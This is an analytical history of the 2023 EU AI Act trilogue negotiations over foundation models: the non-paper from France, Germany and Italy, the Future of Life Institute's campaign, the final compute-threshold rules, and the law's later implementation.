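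As an alternative, the signatories proposed to distinguish between open and closed models. All providers would document their models and carry out internal red-teaming. Those that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while all others would face outside red-teaming and audits. Openness lets independent researchers look for faults, but the plan would exempt even a powerful open model from compulsory outside testing, although its developer could not recall it if someone found a serious fault. A small start-up with a closed model would still face outside red-teaming and audits. The signatories also allowed open providers to withhold business secrets, which left room for dispute about how open a model had to be.

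The negotiators met that evening and continued into the night. Participants called the session "very bumpy and sluggish", according to Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023). They agreed on how to classify high-risk systems and on general guidance for the more powerful foundation models, but hardly discussed the bans and police uses, according to IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023). Parliament opposed funding the AI Office through a management fee, and negotiators had not settled the criteria for the top tier of models, which they now called "high-impact", according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

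One option, described in Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023), was to let the Commission define and designate these models within 18 months of the law's entry into force. That would have postponed the hardest decision again, as the Council had done in December 2022. The negotiators set the next trilogue for 6 December, but the apparent agreement on tiers collapsed in November.

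## November and December 2023: the standoff over foundation models and the deal

Spain turned the understanding of 24 October into a draft dated 5 November, which *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* describes (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Under the draft, every provider of a foundation model would have to document what the model could and could not do and show that it had complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Parliament had by then given up its plan for uniform rules, so the main dispute was over who would define "most powerful". Spain had chosen to leave this to the Commission, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

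On 7 November Spain added a plan for enforcement, which Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises. The Commission alone would enforce certain duties on foundation models. It could open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could require a provider to give it access to the model.

### How the talks broke down

France, Germany and Italy then came out against any rules for foundation models. They probably objected in the Council's telecoms working party on 9 November, and the talks with Parliament probably broke down in a separate meeting on 10 November. Sources disagree on the date of the collapse. Kohn and van Neerven place everything in the working party on 9 November and add that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, but Parliament has no seat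 in a Council working party. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the deadlock to 10 November and places it in the trilogue. Table.Media also reported on a "technical trilogue", a session at which officials prepare the political rounds.

The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so the three needed only one ally. France had also changed its position. Its draft of spring 2022 had put duties directly on the builders of general-purpose AI.

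On 18 November the three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal position document circulated during negotiations. DLA Piper quotes it as calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of "untested norms". Companies would publish technical information about their models, the results of bias studies and the intended uses, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A European body would draw up guidelines. The principles would come from the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 group of rich democracies had just agreed a voluntary code for AI developers. Although the non-paper called self-regulation "mandatory", authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

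The Commission circulated a compromise the next day. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would have to publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of how a model works. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify at first by computing power, would face further monitoring. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

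Parliament rejected self-regulation. It would allow codes of practice only to complement binding transparency rules for all foundation models (Digital Watch, 2023). Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later implementing acts might unblock the talks but was "not the desired scenario". Another technical meeting on 27 November ended without progress, nine days before what was supposed to be the last trilogue.

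### Models or uses

Two days before the non-paper, Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral AI had argued against regulating models. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch argued that criminals can write malware in the programming language C, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The non-paper likewise located the risk in applications rather than in the technology.

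Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha also objected on commercial grounds, fearing that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors just as they were starting to catch up. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of $500 million. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) joined in on 23 November, citing Commission data that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI-enabled product to market under the Act. However, that figure is for companies that sell AI products, many of which would build on somebody else's model, so it could equally support moving some of the compliance work to the model's developer.

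Opponents of the non-paper argued mainly on behalf of those smaller companies. *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* (Marcus) quotes an open letter to the German government, which argued that only the providers of foundation models can deal comprehensively with the models' inherent risks, because only they have access to the training data. Its signatories included Bengio, Russell and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*, Estonia's former president Kaljulaid (2023) warned that the proposal would shift costs from large corporations to start-ups with "neither the ability nor the resources to change the underlying models".

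The comparison with C is weak here because a language model, unlike a programming language, may have learned a bias, for example against applicants with foreign names. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model can test the tool and filter some of the output, but it usually can't inspect the training data or afford to train the model again. This is a strong argument for making developers test their models and pass on what they find. It is a weaker argument for Parliament's proposal to make developers reduce risks to democracy, because those risks depend heavily on what users do.

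The commercial argument against Spain's plan was also weaker than the one against Parliament's, because the heavier duties would have fallen mainly on the leading companies. Most of these were American, though Mistral and Aleph Alpha intended to become leading companies too.

### FLI's campaign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigned for binding rules under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct. *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), its monthly bulletin for supporters, urged lawmakers to put "safety, European innovation, and the democratic process" ahead of corporate profits. Uuk joined the campaign under his own name. He and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI and Skype, argued in an article that failing to regulate foundation models would hurt start-ups.

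FLI set out its detailed case on a web page, *Protect the EU AI Act*. It argued that codes of conduct have no legal force and that companies can leave them when they like, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation. It also said that model cards were already common in the industry and relied on developers' assessments of their own work. FLI recommended compulsory internal and external testing of models, much as it had in July. Its point about codes is persuasive, but it exaggerated when it accused the three governments of wanting to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". The non-paper would have required some disclosure and allowed for penalties later.

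The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the comparison table, *Miles Apart* (2023), on 21 November. *Miles Apart* compared the non-paper with other European and American proposals and found that the non-paper had the fewest provisions on foundation models, fewer even than a recent White House executive order. FLI added that the non-paper lacked safety obligations found in earlier proposals, including the Council's own position. This gave the Council too much credit, because it had put off deciding what those obligations were.

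FLI also cited a poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, and counted "over 80% of the European public polled" among the opponents of the three governments. The bulletin did not give the poll question, but described the poll as showing support for robust AI regulation in general. That is a separate issue from whether duties should fall on models or applications, on which few respondents are likely to have had a view.

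FLI's own publications emphasized different causes of the standoff. In the bulletin, FLI blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with German and French ones. On the web page, it presumed that the three governments wanted to protect Aleph Alpha and Mistral. American and European companies did both lobby. Google's October paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), warned against several overlapping tiers and asked negotiators to reject the one for systems "at scale". Still, the governments' sudden change of course is easier to explain by their interest in companies at home.

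The campaign's tone was very different from that of issue 33, where Uuk had set out the German AI Association's demands without comment. Yet FLI used the newsletter to support the campaign. The bulletin's list of resources began with an invitation to subscribe to the newsletter.

### The agreement of 8 December

The final trilogue opened on 6 December. Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on the 8th, after more than 37 hours of discussion, Agence Europe reported. They settled the remaining disputes at the level of principle and left officials to draft the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*. The 2024 text therefore shows more precisely what they agreed.

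The law puts four main duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. They must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also evaluate their models (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

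The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities behind systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold based on factors such as test results or the number of users. The final text kept Spain's figure of 10,000 business users as a sign of wide reach, but not the separate tier for widely used systems. The agreed compute threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4, which was already on the market, while Spain's might not have been.

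*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) counted 25 requirements, most of them to disclose information to governments or to other companies. The only information developers must disclose to the public is a summary of their training data. The law gives outside researchers no right of access to models and has no system for users to report harms. FLI had wanted vetted researchers to have access and outside assessors to approve models before release, but it got neither. By August 2024, an estimated eight models exceeded the threshold, including Mistral Large, whose developer had argued against regulating models at all.

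Open-source developers who release a model under a free and open licence got a partial exemption. They don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so it helps a university group but not developers of the most capable models.

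Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament had proposed 2% or €10 million. The higher maximum cited in reports of the deal, 7% or €35 million, applies to violations of the Act's bans on certain AI practices.

Parliament conceded more on policing. It had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but the law allows police to use it in cases close to those Spain had suggested in October, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In exchange, Parliament secured bans on indiscriminately scraping facial images from the internet or security camera footage, and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

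The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the agreement "a major step forward" in *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023) and gave part of the credit to pushback from experts and civil society. The timing limits that claim, because the Commission's text of 19 November already had two tiers, a compute criterion and codes of practice two days before FLI published its table. The text lacked sanctions. Outside pressure may have helped Parliament insist on them, but Parliament was already refusing voluntary rules.

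### One model under three texts

A rough calculation shows what the threshold means for a mid-sized model. Engineers estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 2 model of July 2023, therefore takes

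6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This is about one-twelfth of 10^25. The developer would need to train a model of the same size on about 24 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The model would still count as general-purpose AI under the Commission's later guidance. That guidance sets the threshold at 10^23 operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025).

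If a company sells access to this model and the Commission does not designate the model as a systemic risk, the company has these main duties under the three texts.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Show that it has identified and reduced foreseeable risks | Left to the code of conduct | No general duty |
| Training data | Check sources for suitability and bias; summarise copyrighted material | Publish results of bias studies | Publish a summary of training data; have a copyright policy |
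| Documentation | Extensive documents and instructions for companies that build on the model | Publish technical information and intended uses | Documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model |
| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover or €10 million | None at first; possible after repeated breaches | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Parliament's text would also have required the company to register the model and limit its energy use. The final law requires neither, though the documentation must include energy consumption. For a model of this size, the deal's requirements are closer to the non-paper's, but their enforceability is closer to what Parliament wanted. That suited the three governments better than the headlines about their defeat might suggest. The firm with the recruitment tool gets information about the model, but the law does not require the developer to fix the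 bias.

Compute is still an imperfect measure, as European companies complained in October. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold, but this helps only if someone notices the model in time.

### Reactions on the EA Forum and LessWrong

Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the deal in *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* (2023), posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk. Levin was cautiously pleased with what the deal might do to prevent catastrophes. The EU has about 17% of the world economy, enough to give it moderate influence over American and British developers. Levin thought rules on training could have effects beyond Europe, because a company can adapt a chatbot to each market but is unlikely to train a separate model for each. The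 deal's threshold was also a tenth of the one for reporting to the US government under the White House order. But much depended on the AI Office and the standards bodies, and Levin encouraged readers to work there.

Commenters on the EA Forum were mostly positive, and one was "pleasantly surprised" by the result. Another worried about the treatment of open-source models, on which early reports conflicted, and thought it could decide whether the law was good or gave only an appearance of safety. The final text largely resolves that worry for models above the threshold. LessWrong readers objected to the drafting. One asked what would happen to Levin's list of six banned uses "when someone thinks of a seventh". The question was fair, because adding a ban means amending the law.

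The longest exchange was about campaigning. A commenter named Akash argued that Levin had left out the public fight of November, and that people in AI policy, including Open Philanthropy, undervalued advocacy. Levin agreed that advocacy had played an important part, but doubted that people should have shifted effort to it from policy research or work in Brussels. Neither could show how much the campaign had affected the outcome. In a later comment, Levin attributed the outcome instead to negotiators finding a way to concentrate the costs on the most dangerous systems.

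### What became of the law

The EU formally adopted the Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July (Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt, *Understanding the EU AI Act*, 2025), and it entered into force on 1 August. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2025). Mistral was among the first companies to say it would sign the code, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi told Tech Policy Press. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, a date the newsletter previewed in *The August Countdown* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). In spring 2026 Parliament voted by 569 to 45 to delay the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety laws, the newsletter reported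 in *Bridging the Atlantic* (Future of Life Institute). Negotiators then failed to agree on the delay at a trilogue that spring, mainly because they disagreed about machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute, *Trilogue Breakdown*).
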